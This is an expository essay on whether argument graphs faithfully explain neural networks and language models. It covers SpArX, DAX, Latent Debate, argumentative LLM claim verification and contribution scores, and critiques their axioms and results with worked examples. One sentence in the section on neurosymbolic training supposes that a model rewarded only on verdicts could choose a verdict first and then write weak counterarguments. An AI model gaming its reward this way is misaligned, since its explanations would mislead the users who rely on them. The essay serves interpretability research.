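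Biases cause another mismatch. Sukpanichnant and colleagues divide each neuron's bias equally among its parents. For example, a neuron with bias 1 and positive relevance might have two parents, one contributing −0.2 through a negative weight and the other contributing 0.7. Adding half of the bias to each gives 0.3 and 1.2, so both parents appear as supporters. But increasing the first parent's activation lowers the neuron's activation, so that support works as an attack even though the graph satisfies all twelve properties.

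### Tests with images and people

Sukpanichnant and colleagues tried their method on three photos, using VGG16. Its last convolutional layer has too many neurons to show, so they grouped the neurons either by filter, as DAX does, or with a technique from Google researchers that also accounts for position in the image. They took the strengths from LRP in both cases, and all twelve properties still hold after grouping.

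The two groupings produced different explanations. For a photo that the network labelled "diaper", grouping by filter showed the baby as the main support for the label and the diaper as an attack on it. The Google grouping showed the background and the diaper as the main supports and gave the baby less weight. For a barbell, grouping by filter ranked the plates above the background, while the Google grouping ranked them below it. Sukpanichnant and colleagues leave open which grouping is more faithful. They judged the pictures by eye, without a user study or a numerical measure.

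Albini and colleagues ran a numerical test, which they call deep-fidelity. They paired similar inputs that got similar outputs, and found that the inner activations could still differ by 19 to 41 per cent on average. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs would not capture these differences. When they kept only the pairs with similar inner activations, the differences between the strengths in the explanations shrank by 32 to 56 per cent. So the explanations do change with the network's inner values, as expected, since the strengths are computed from those values. The test also ignores the signs of the edges, so swapping every attack and support in the text version would not change the score.

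They also recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge explanations of a classifier that sorts news into four topics. Each hidden argument appeared as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most. The results were:

- over 97 per cent of answers matched a word cloud to a topic that it strongly supports
- 65.5 per cent picked the phrase that fits a cloud, where guessing would give 25 per cent
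- over 80 per cent named the right topic after seeing only the strongest supporter and attacker
- over 96 per cent matched a phrase to a topic that it strongly supports
- 85 per cent picked the supporting word over the attacking one

Participants also rated DAX as giving more insight into the network than LIME or SHAP, another method that scores input features. They trusted DAX more than SHAP, but not significantly more than LIME.

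These are good results for comprehensibility. But the classifier got all the articles right with at least 95 per cent confidence, so the evidence a reader would find sensible was likely to be the evidence the classifier used. A graph of sensible words that the network hadn't used could have scored well too. We also can't tell from the study whether monotonicity helped, because DAX also differed from LIME and SHAP in its layout and its hidden layer, and no group saw a similar graph that violated monotonicity.

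### What did the axioms contribute?

The axioms partly guided the design of DAX. Additive monotonicity rules out raw activations as strengths and favours scores that add up, such as LRP. It doesn't specify how to group the neurons, and the grouping determined whether the diaper counted for or against the class "diaper".

The axioms are less useful for checking SpArX. A compressed logistic network is still a logistic network, so by Potyka's theorem, reworded for real weights, it satisfies the axioms however badly the merging went. The toy XOR network, whose hidden neurons compute x − y and y − x, is an extreme example. If the two neurons stay in separate groups, the network is unchanged and both unfaithfulness scores are 0. If they are merged into one group, their incoming weights average to 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. Over the four possible inputs, its input-output unfaithfulness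 is 2 and its structural unfaithfulness is 4. But an edge of weight 0 leaves its target unchanged, as the axioms require, so this useless graph also satisfies them.

That leaves the unfaithfulness measures to separate good graphs from bad ones, and they are calculated only on the data supplied. Both can give a bad graph a good score in the earlier loan example, where income and postcode go together. Suppose the network has one hidden neuron that copies the applicant's income and another that copies a rating of her postcode, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first lowers the loan score with weight −1, and the second raises it with weight 3. If income and postcode rating are equal for every applicant in the data, any other two weights that add up to 2 would fit the data equally well. The two neurons have the same output on this data, so SpArX merges them at distance 0. The merged neuron takes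 half of each input and has an outgoing weight of 2.

For an applicant with 0.4 on both inputs, the network and the graph both give 0.8. Their outputs and hidden values match for every applicant in the data, so both unfaithfulness scores are 0. Suppose her income then rises to 0.8 and she doesn't move, so her other input stays at 0.4. Her score rises to 1.2 in the graph, where income supports the merged neuron and that neuron supports the loan, but it falls to 0.4 in the network.

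## Can an argument graph stand in for a language model?

SpArX and DAX build their arguments out of neurons. A language model has too many neurons for that, so Chen and colleagues use whole hidden states. Their method, Latent Debate, turns the hidden states of a model classifying a claim as true or false into a graph of about 200 arguments. The graph gives the same answer as the model on 84 to 97 per cent of claims, depending on the model. But the graph's edges hardly resemble the connections in the model, and on two of the three models a single hidden state matches the model's answer more often than the whole graph does.

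### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

A hidden state is a long list of numbers with no obvious opinion about anything. Chen and colleagues get an opinion out of it with the logit lens, a technique from 2020. It takes the matrix W that normally converts the last hidden state into logits and applies it to an earlier one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what this leaves off. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state h, so the model's logits depend on h and on all the updates still to come. The logit lens sets those later updates to 0:

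- model: logits = normalise(h + Σ later updates) × W
- logit lens: logits = normalise(h) × W

The reading shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Chen and colleagues keep only the logits for "True" and "False", turn them into probabilities, and rescale the result to run from −1 (certainly False) to 1 (certainly True).

Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gives no sensible predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of two other models, its top prediction is often just the input token. It also systematically favours some words over others. They put this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large model from one family. They conclude that we can't interpret the readings from successive layers as a belief that responds to evidence,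 since a rational agent's beliefs don't drift in a predictable direction.

The risk for Latent Debate is that the lens may favour "True" over "False" in the middle layers whatever the claim is. Each of those layers would then count as an argument for the claim.

### The formula and the football example

Chen and colleagues calculate the base score by multiplying each reading by a weight for its token. The weight is how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed, as measured by a separate language model. Removing "not" from "Tokyo is not in Japan" changes the meaning a lot, so "not" gets a high weight.

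If E is the sum of the parents' final strengths, an argument's final strength is:

σ(a) = tanh(E) + β(a) × (1 − tanh|E|)

The argument's strength moves a fraction tanh|E| of the way from its base score to 1 if E is positive, or to −1 if E is negative.

An edge is a support if the parent and its target lean the same way, towards True or False, and an attack if they lean opposite ways. If the parent's lean flips during the calculation, the edge changes type. Chen and colleagues use a signed scale because the usual one would give the wrong direction of influence. For example, if 0.5 is neutral on the usual scale, an argument at 0.3 leans towards False, yet as a supporter it would push its target up.

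Their worked example has four arguments about an afternoon:

- football: we should go and play (0.5)
- rain: we had better not, because it may rain (−0.5)
- forecast: there will be no rain today (0.1)
- fun: playing will be fun and refreshing (0.6)

The forecast attacks rain, rain attacks football, and fun supports football. For rain, E is 0.1 and tanh(0.1) is about 0.10, so rain moves 10 per cent of the way from −0.5 to 1 and ends at −0.35. For football, E is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 and tanh(0.25) is about 0.24, so football moves 24 per cent of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.62.

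The labels "attack" and "support" did not affect this result. The formula adds signed numbers, and the labels only describe which signs agree. If we swapped every label in the graph, football would still end at 0.62.

### What the monotonicity proof proves

Chen and colleagues prove monotonicity by differentiating the formula with respect to E:

- if E ≥ 0, the slope is (1 − tanh²E) × (1 − β(a))
- if E < 0, the slope is (1 − tanh²E) × (1 + β(a))

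Both are at least 0, because β(a) lies between −1 and 1. So for a single argument with a fixed base score, a higher sum never gives a lower final strength. The proof is correct, but it covers only the surrogate's arithmetic and uses no facts about language models.

They take the result to mean that attackers weaken an argument and supporters strengthen it, but this doesn't follow. An argument at −0.5 with one supporter at −0.3 ends at −0.65, so the supporter has lowered its strength. Ignoring the sign and measuring strength by size alone doesn't solve the problem. The supporter would then strengthen the argument, since 0.65 is more than 0.5, but an attacker at −0.9 would move an argument from 0.1 to −0.69, making it almost seven times as strong.

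The same two examples show that balance fails under either measure of strength. This is partly because Baroni and colleagues define the axioms for scales that run from weak to strong. They include two older semantics with strengths from −1 to 1, but in those an argument at −1 is as weak as possible and has no effect. In Latent Debate, an argument at 0 has no effect and one at −1 has the largest effect.

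We can repair this by calling every parent that leans True a supporter and every parent that leans False an attacker, comparing them by size, and letting σ measure the target's lean towards True. If the supporters and attackers match, E is 0 and the argument keeps its base score. If the supporters are stronger in the pairing sense, E is positive and the argument's score rises, unless it is already at 1. The same holds in reverse for attackers, so balance and monotonicity hold except at the two extremes. However, the graph no longer reads like a debate. In the football example, "there will be no rain today" would now *support* "we had better not, because it may rain".

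Directionality holds without modification, as it does under the logistic rule, because an argument's final strength depends only on its base score and its parents.

### How often does the graph agree with the model?

The arguments come from the last five or six tokens of the prompt, which ends with "The statement is True or False:". By then the model has seen the whole claim. Each token has one argument per layer, except in the final layer, which Chen and colleagues leave out. Six tokens in a 32-layer model such as Llama-8B therefore give 6 × 31 = 186 arguments. Within each layer, each token's argument has an edge to the next token's. The last token's argument also has an edge to the same token's argument one layer up. The verdict comes from the last token's argument in the highest remaining layer.

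They compared this verdict with the model's own answer on six datasets of 500 claims each. The average agreement, in per cent, was:

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument picked at random | 70.5 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| Average of all arguments | 80.0 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority vote of all arguments | 80.0 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Graph without token weights | 80.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
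| Full graph | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Top right argument's base score alone | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

The full graph beats averaging and voting on all three models, though it beats voting by only 0.1 points on Mistral-7B. Without the token weights, the graph still adds 5 points on Llama-13B, but it does no better than a plain average on Llama-8B and Mistral-7B. On those two models, then, the gain over averaging depends on weights from an outside model that has no information about how the language model works. Comparing the graph with an average that used the same weights would show how much the graph itself adds, but Chen and colleagues don't report such an average.

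Some of the agreement may also be trivial. On one dataset, MuSiQue, the average, the vote and all three versions of the graph agree with Llama-8B on exactly 77.0 per cent of claims. The simplest explanation is that all five give one fixed answer whatever the claim, and Llama-8B gives that answer 77 per cent of the time. The experiments don't include a surrogate that always answers "True" or always answers "False", so we can't check this explanation.

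The last row of the table, which comes from the appendix, is the most problematic for the method. The graph's calculation ends at the top right argument. That argument's base score is already a verdict, which the graph then adjusts using the other arguments. On Llama-8B and Mistral-7B, the adjustment moves the verdict away from the model's answer more often than towards it.

Chen and colleagues reply that one hidden state imitates only the model's output, while a structured surrogate should also reflect how the model gets there. They are right about the single state, which sits just before the final layer, so it is bound to be close to the answer and explains almost nothing. But their reply helps the graph only if its structure matches how the model reaches its output. They acknowledge that their faithfulness results "do not have a significant advantage over simpler methods", and the method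 handles only two-way decisions and depends on choices about tokens, edges and weights.

### The wiring

In Chen and colleagues' own formula for a transformer, a hidden state depends on the states of the same token and all earlier tokens in the layer below. With six tokens, that makes 21 dependencies between each pair of neighbouring layers. The graph has an edge for one of them, from the last token's state to the same token's state in the next layer. It has an indirect path for each of the other five that lead into the last token, and no path for the remaining 15.

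The missing connections include the most basic one in the model, the residual stream. For every token except the last, the graph has no path from the token's hidden state to its state one layer up. If we read directionality as a claim about the model, changing the state of "or" in layer 10 should not change its state in layer 11. But in the model, the layer 11 state is the layer 10 state plus an update, so it will change unless the update exactly cancels the difference.

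Most of the edges that the graph does have join states that don't affect each other. For Llama-8B, 155 of its 185 edges run between neighbouring tokens in the same layer, and the model computes all of those states from the layer below. (A charitable reader could take these edges as shorthand for attention, which does carry information to later tokens, but one layer up.)

Chen and colleagues say they left out the same-token edges because these edges brought no clear benefit. To test this, they tried other layouts on the same six datasets. The original layout agrees with the model on 84.3 per cent of claims in this comparison. Adding an edge from every state to the same token's next state cuts agreement to 58.6 per cent. Connecting every state to all later tokens in its layer and to the same token in all higher layers lowers it to 47.8 per cent, no better than chance.

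This is more likely due to the graph's arithmetic than to the residual stream being unimportant. Every edge in the graph counts equally, whereas the model's connections have learned weights. In the original layout, each argument has a single path to the verdict. With the same-token edges added, the first token's argument in the lowest layer has 324,632 paths to the verdict, and noisy readings from early layers can add up along all of them.

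Double-counting is also a problem, even in the original layout. The last token's state in layer 20 already contains its state from layer 19, so its base score already reflects layer 19's contribution. The graph then adds layer 19's final strength on top, which counts the same evidence again, and this can happen across thirty layers. Suppose the last token's state leans 0.3 towards True and the next few layers copy it unchanged. If we ignore the other tokens, the final strengths are 0.30, 0.50, 0.63 and 0.69, and they approach 0.74.

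The original layout has the attractive property that moving any base score towards True can never move the verdict towards False. Every argument has only one outgoing edge, so the graph is a tree and the monotonicity result holds all the way up. As a claim about the model, this is bold, because it rules out two hidden states that each favour True but together favour False, like the two drugs that work separately and harm together. It's also hard to test. Changing one hidden state in the model changes the later states computed from it, and the graph can't predict their new base scores. Getting those scores requires running the model again with the changed state, which Chen and colleagues didn't do.

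### Detecting wrong answers

Latent Debate can also flag claims that the model gets wrong, which Chen and colleagues call hallucinations. They divide the layers into lower, middle and upper thirds and compute five features for each third: the number of attacks, and the average and variance of the strengths before and after applying the semantics. They then train a small classifier to predict errors from these features.

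Chen and colleagues score the classifier by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier averages 0.82 over the six datasets, which ties with SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the model's last layer directly. When both detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other five, Latent Debate scored 0.75 and SAPLMA 0.69. The top-right argument alone gets only 0.58 on Llama-8B, so using many hidden states helps on this task.

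It is much less clear that running the semantics helps. Both measures of strength became less informative about errors afterwards. Used alone, the variance reaches 0.77 with the base scores but only 0.71 with the final strengths, and the average falls from 0.74 to 0.64. The number of attacks reaches 0.58. The final strengths could still add something to the combined classifier, but Chen and colleagues don't test the classifier without them.

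They also tried replacing the logit lens with Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, which first passes each hidden state through a learned correction for its layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A × h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. As a check, they removed the directions in a hidden state that matter most to the tuned lens, and this tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

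On three datasets, the tuned lens raised the graph's average agreement with the model from 86.6 to 93.2 per cent, but cut the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.87 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training distorts information in the middle layers that bears on whether the answer is true. (They say this comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the agreement figures for the logit lens are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B elsewhere in the paper, so it may mix two models.)

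The higher agreement is expected because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from every layer. With a perfect tuned lens, every argument would match the model's final answer, so the graph would always agree with the model but would contain no conflicting arguments.

### Graphs that make the decision

An argument graph doesn't have to match a model if the graph itself makes the decision. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, in which the arguments are ordinary sentences. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. In response to a second prompt, the model rates how convincing each argument is, from 0 to 100 per cent, and these ratings become the base scores. DF-QuAD computes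 the claim's final strength, and the system answers "True" if that strength is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has a base score of 0.85 and the attacking argument has 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75, which correctly labels it "True". From a neutral base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given the claim only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.7, so most of its final score came from its own base score rather than from the arguments.

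The accuracy results support the same conclusion. Freedman and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy was 61 per cent with one argument on each side and a neutral base score for the claim. It rose to 67 per cent when the model also supplied the claim's base score, but simply asking the model whether the claim was true gave the same average.

The graph adds a way for people to dispute the decision. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side, or raising the base score of one already there, never lowers the claim's final strength. Doing the same with an argument against the claim never raises it. This is monotonicity applied to a whole graph, and it holds because their graphs are trees. In one example, the system wrongly rejects a claim because of an attacker with a base score of 0.9. A user spots the bad reasoning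 and lowers the score to 0.5, which changes the answer to "True".

A guarantee like this would help the loan applicant, because changing the graph changes the decision. But it doesn't guarantee that every objection will have an effect. If the claim had a second attacker with strength 1, lowering the first attacker's strength would change nothing under DF-QuAD. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. Researchers have since adapted the approach to forecasting, according to *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026).

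*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the model for this job. The model writes as many arguments as it can on each side, and a trained scorer supplies the base scores. The claim always starts at 0.5. A final strength of at most 1/3 means "False", at least 2/3 means "True", and anything between means "Uncertain". DF-QuAD is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the verdict back to the base scores and correct them. The model that writes the arguments learns by reinforcement, and its reward increases as the claim's strength gets closer to the right range.

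Freedman and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as faithful by construction. This is true of the step from scored arguments to verdict, where the axioms govern the actual calculation, but it doesn't cover how the model wrote the arguments or why it scored them as it did. The arguments don't have to rest on retrieved evidence, and Freedman and colleagues leave adding such evidence for future work. Since the reward depends only on the verdict, a model could in principle learn to choose a verdict first and then write weak arguments for the other side.

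The model may also repeat an argument, even though the prompt asks for unique ones, and this can change the verdict. A claim with one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.5 ends at 0.55, which is "Uncertain". If the model makes the supporting point twice in different words, DF-QuAD combines the two into a strength of 0.84, and the claim ends at 0.67, which is "True".

The clearest evidence about the scores comes from a separate check of how well they rank arguments by quality. The test set has groups of arguments that another model wrote in descending order of strength, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement with that order. The first accuracy column is for a balanced set of claims, and the second is for real-world claims, averaged over the three possible answers:

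| Source of the base scores | Accuracy, balanced set | Accuracy, real-world claims | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained model | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.88 |
| Scorer trained mainly on verdicts | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.71 |
| Same, also trained on rankings and paraphrases | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.92 |

Asking the untrained model directly gives 63.5 and 45.4 per cent, so the scorer in the second row does slightly better than using no graph. But it ranks arguments worse than the untrained model does. Freedman and colleagues think noise in the synthetic data may be part of the cause. Training on rankings corrects the order but loses the gain on the balanced set. Although all three versions satisfy the same axioms, the one that gets the most balanced-set claims right would be the least useful to someone who reads a base score as the quality of an argument.

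## Do scores for each part's contribution obey axioms of their own?

The compressed Iris network is a graph with 540 edges, which few people would read. A common alternative is to give each argument a contribution score, a single number for how much it changed the final strength of the argument being explained (the topic). A semantics determines the strengths but not how to divide the credit for them, so researchers have proposed separate principles for contribution scores. None of the usual scores satisfies all of these principles.

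### Three scores on one graph

Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to open on Saturday, and opening has a base score of 0.5. A possible street festival, with a base score of 0.6, supports three arguments with base scores of 0. "More people will walk past" supports opening, while "deliveries can't get through" and "customers can't park" attack it. Under DF-QuAD, each of the three arguments has a final score of 0.6, and opening has a final score of 0.38.

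Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, analyse these scores, among others:

- removal-based: the topic's final strength minus what it would be without the argument
- gradient-based: the rate at which the topic's final strength changes when the argument's base score rises slightly
- Shapley-based: the average change in the topic when the argument joins the graph, over every order in which the arguments could join

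Without the festival, the three middle arguments have strength 0 and opening stays at 0.50, so the festival's removal score is 0.38 − 0.50 = −0.12. Raising its base score from 0.60 to 0.61 lifts opening from 0.380 to 0.381, which gives a gradient of about 0.10. The festival changes nothing if it joins first. It changes opening by −0.10 on average if it joins second, by −0.14 if third and by −0.12 if last. Its Shapley score is the average of these four changes, −0.09.

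| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| More people will walk past | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Deliveries can't get through | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Customers can't park | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.06 | +0.14 | −0.12 |

The scores differ on whether the festival counts for or against opening because they measure the effects of different changes. Cancelling the festival would strengthen the case for opening, but so would making the festival slightly more certain.

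### Which score meets which principle

Kampik and colleagues checked the scores under five semantics, including DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, on graphs without loops:

| Principle | Condition | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality | An argument with no path to the topic scores 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution existence | If the topic has moved from its base score, some argument has a non-zero score | some semantics | some semantics | yes |
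| Quantitative contribution existence | The scores add up to the topic's change | no | no | yes |
| Local faithfulness | Slightly raising the base score of an argument with a positive score strengthens the topic, and the reverse for a negative score | no | yes | no |
| Counterfactuality | Deleting an argument with a positive score weakens the topic, deleting one with a negative score strengthens it, and deleting one with score 0 changes nothing | yes | no | no |

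Only one score meets each of the last three principles, and in two of these cases the principle almost repeats the score's definition. The removal score is defined as the effect of deleting an argument, so it meets counterfactuality under any semantics. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they call it "arguably pointless" to invent a matching principle for a fourth score, which cuts an argument's incoming edges before measuring its effect. The table can still help users choose a score once they know what to ask, but it can't rank the scores.

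Contribution existence is harder to satisfy. Suppose a loan application starts with a strength of 0.5 and has two attackers at full strength, a recent default and no income. Under DF-QuAD, its strength falls to 0. Deleting either attacker leaves it at 0, so both attackers have removal scores of 0, and their gradients are also 0. An applicant who saw these scores would wrongly conclude that nothing had counted against her. Shapley scores avoid this problem by giving each attacker −0.25.

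Quadratic energy avoids this failure, but removal scores can still become tiny. Ten supporters at full strength raise an argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.995. Each supporter has a Shapley score of about 0.05 but a removal score of about 0.001.

The paper also says that removal scores satisfy contribution existence under quadratic energy, which is false. In one counterexample, a topic with base score 0.5 has a supporter x with base score 1 and two other supporters with base score 0. x attacks those two, and another argument z, also with base score 1, supports them. The attack and support cancel, so the two stay at 0 and the topic ends at 0.75. Deleting x raises them to 0.5 each, and together they replace its contribution exactly. Deleting any other argument also leaves the topic at 0.75, so every removal score is 0 even though the topic has risen 0.25 above its base score. Redundant pathways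 cause the same problem when researchers ablate parts of a network.

### Why a monotone semantics doesn't settle the sign

DF-QuAD is monotone, and every edge in the shopkeeper's graph behaves as its label says. If p is the festival's base score, the final strength of opening is 0.5 − 0.5 × p × (1 − p):

| Festival | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

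Raising the festival's strength weakens the case for opening until that strength reaches 0.5, then strengthens it. The festival acts through two attackers and one supporter. DF-QuAD multiplies the attackers' factors together, so the stronger one attacker is, the less the other adds, while the supporter keeps its full effect. The attackers' combined effect therefore grows faster than the supporter's below 0.5 and more slowly above it.

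A single sign cannot describe this curve. Kampik and colleagues consider a principle called strong faithfulness, which would require a score's sign to stay correct for changes of any size, but they reject it as too strong for general graphs. Local faithfulness covers only small changes, so the gradient score can satisfy it.

*Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2023) proves that, under DF-QuAD, the sign of an argument's gradient score is predictable when only one path connects the argument to the topic. This result doesn't cover the festival example, which has three paths.

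Even in a tree, where each argument has a single path, the scores can rank arguments differently. In a film-review example from Kampik and colleagues, good acting and directing helped the film and the writing hurt it under every score. But one of the actors mattered more than the directing when measured by removal (0.011 against 0.008) and less when measured by Shapley value (0.006 against 0.011).

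Contribution scores can also show that a semantics isn't monotone. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs that have only attacks. Under the counting semantics, adding a second attacker raises an argument's strength from 0.02 to 0.26. This happens because the semantics divides by a number that depends on the whole graph, and the extra edge changes that number. The paper's Shapley-based measure correctly reflects this effect by giving an attack a contribution of +0.11 to its target's strength.

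### Groups, contrasts and desired changes

Scores for single arguments can miss how arguments work together. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients recover untreated, 70 per cent with either of the two drugs that react badly with each other, and 30 per cent with both. For a patient on both, each drug has a removal score of −40 points. Removing both would lower the recovery rate by 10 points, so the pair scores +10. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives a graph where the sign reverses in the same way under quadratic energy.

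The Shapley score loses its main advantage, that the scores add up to the total change, when it is extended to sets of arguments. If we treat the delivery and parking problems as one group in the shopkeeper's graph, the group scores −0.21, whereas its members scored −0.09 each. Adding the other two scores from the table to the group's score gives −0.15, but opening fell by only 0.12. The mismatch arises because scoring a group divides the credit among a different set of players than scoring a single argument does. This matters for compressed networks, where each argument already stands for a group of neurons that somebody chose.

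A different set of scores is used to explain "why this rather than that?" In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) subtract an argument's score for one topic from its score for another. In their toy example, stripes and a plant diet both support "zebra", and each has a removal score of 0.125. Stripes attack "horse", while a plant diet supports it, so for "zebra rather than horse", stripes score 0.375 and the diet scores −0.125.

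They then trained a small network to sort criminal defendants into low, medium and high risk, using labels altered to teach it a racial bias. For one African-American defendant whom the network rated medium, race had the weakest gradient score of the eight inputs for "medium" alone (−0.0175) but the strongest for "medium rather than low" (0.2764). This is probably because the altered labels pushed African-American defendants both from low to medium and from medium to high, so the two effects nearly cancelled in the score for "medium" alone.

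Across 141 such defendants, the average rank of race moved from 5.16 to 2.62. However, the researchers picked defendants whose rating fell to low when only the race input was changed, so they knew that race mattered in every case. The experiment doesn't measure how often the contrastive score would indicate bias when race made no difference.

In their 2026 work on strength changes, Kampik and colleagues replace contribution scores with a list of changes to base scores. The user states a ranking, such as "accept" above "reject", and says which base scores may change. The method looks for a small total change that produces this ranking. For the shopkeeper, this can be more useful than the gradient of +0.10. If "stay closed" has strength 0.55, no change to the festival's base score will make opening the stronger option, since opening never exceeds 0.50. Their heuristic search often finds a suitable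 change in small layered graphs, but only in special cases can they guarantee that one exists. A user can check a proposed change by recomputing the graph.

### Do the scores survive compression?

If a graph comes from a compressed network, its scores should resemble those of the original. Peacock and colleagues tested this on four datasets by compressing networks with SpArX. They compared each merged neuron's score with the average score of the neurons it replaced, and did the same for edges. The ranges across datasets and compression levels were:

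| Measure | Arguments | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the original | 0.78 to 0.995 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| Share of the top ten that stayed in the top ten | 47% to 93% | 23% to 62% |

At 90 per cent compression, 47 to 53 per cent of the top ten arguments stayed in the top ten on three datasets, and 75 per cent did on the fourth, Iris. The overlap on Iris was higher at 90 per cent compression than at 10 per cent, perhaps because so few arguments were left to fill the ten places.

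This doesn't show that edges are inherently more fragile. The argument scores used gradients, on networks with 10 to 100 neurons per hidden layer. The edge scores used approximate Shapley values, on networks with only 2 to 10, because Shapley values take so much computation. Neither score uses edge weights, so a connection with weight 12 counts the same as one with weight 0.1. High agreement therefore shows that two simplified graphs resemble each other, but it doesn't show that a neuron's influence on the network survived.

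The average shift in edge rank also conflicts with the correlations. At every compression level, edges moved by about 30 per cent of the ranking's length on average, close to the roughly 33 per cent expected between two unrelated rankings. But many of the edge rankings reached a Spearman correlation of 0.8, which allows an average shift of at most 18 per cent unless many scores are tied. Peacock and colleagues note the tension and attribute it to correlation capturing only the overall pattern.

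Their last experiment is closer to an intervention, and it does use the weights. They searched for new edge weights in the compressed graph that would give an output a chosen strength, then copied those weights back to the full network. The output reached the chosen strength in only 2 to 21 per cent of cases, though it moved closer in 80 to 99.5 per cent. Part of the shortfall may come from the copying, which divides each new weight by the number of edges that SpArX merged. SpArX averages a group's incoming weights, so those should not be divided.

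### What happened with feature attribution

Research on feature attribution, which scores a model's inputs, has a longer history with axioms. Its best-known result comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a group's earnings among its members, and set four conditions:

- efficiency: the shares add up to the total
- symmetry: members who add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares
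- null player: a member who never adds anything gets nothing
- additivity: if two games are combined into one, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Balance and monotonicity are far less restrictive, since infinitely many semantics satisfy both. SHAP applies Shapley's rule to a model's inputs, so it has an unusually strong axiomatic justification.

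*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, scores can satisfy two such axioms and still be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds to changes near the input. The axioms are completeness (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output) and linearity (if a model is a sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs). SHAP satisfies both, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

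To see why, suppose a loan model whose only input is income outputs 0.2 at a baseline income of 0 and 0.7 for an applicant whose income is 0.5. Completeness fixes the score for income at +0.5, whether the output rises or falls beyond her income. She therefore can't tell from the score whether earning more would help. The theorem uses linearity to extend this to models with many inputs.

A score can still be useful if the baseline is well chosen or if we already know enough about the network, but the useful information then comes from that choice or knowledge, not from the axioms. If the baseline were 0.49, the sign of the score would show whether the output was rising just below her income. The theorem also describes what can happen somewhere in a large class of models, so a particular network may not have this problem. If we already know that its output never falls as income rises, a positive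 score for an income above the baseline is not misleading about direction.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to balance and monotonicity, because they restrict strengths, not contribution scores. It is most relevant to the Shapley-based score, which was −0.09 for the festival even though a stronger festival would have helped. This kind of failure can't occur in a tree under a monotone semantics, but it can in graphs translated from neural networks. With enough hidden neurons, such graphs can approximate almost any continuous function, and the theorem requires this sort of richness.

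The gradient score avoids this problem because it doesn't have to add up to a total, but it only measures the effect of tiny changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. For the loan applicant, that means running the network again with a higher income.

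## Do transformer components add up evidence for and against an answer?

An argument graph of a language model could be more faithful than Chen and colleagues' if it started from the model's actual connections. The easiest ones to read are at the output, where researchers can calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. Several studies have used these amounts to work out which parts of a model count for an answer and which count against it.

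### A logit is a sum

At the last token, the residual stream ends up as the token's starting vector x₀ plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. To get the logit for a token t, the model divides this total by a number s that measures its size. It then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a fixed list of numbers u(t) and adds up the products (written as a dot below). It could equally do this to each output separately, so:

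logit(t) = (x₀ · u(t)) / s + Σ over components of (component's output · u(t)) / s

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, and the method of calculating these terms is direct logit attribution.

Suppose the stream has only two entries, x₀ is 0, and u("Mary") is (1, 0.5). Head A adds (3, 0) and head B adds (−2, 1). The total is (1, 1), and s, the root mean square of its entries, is 1. The logit for "Mary" is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A contributes 3 and B contributes −1.5. This split treats s as a constant, but removing B would change s, so we can't predict the logit without B by subtracting −1.5.

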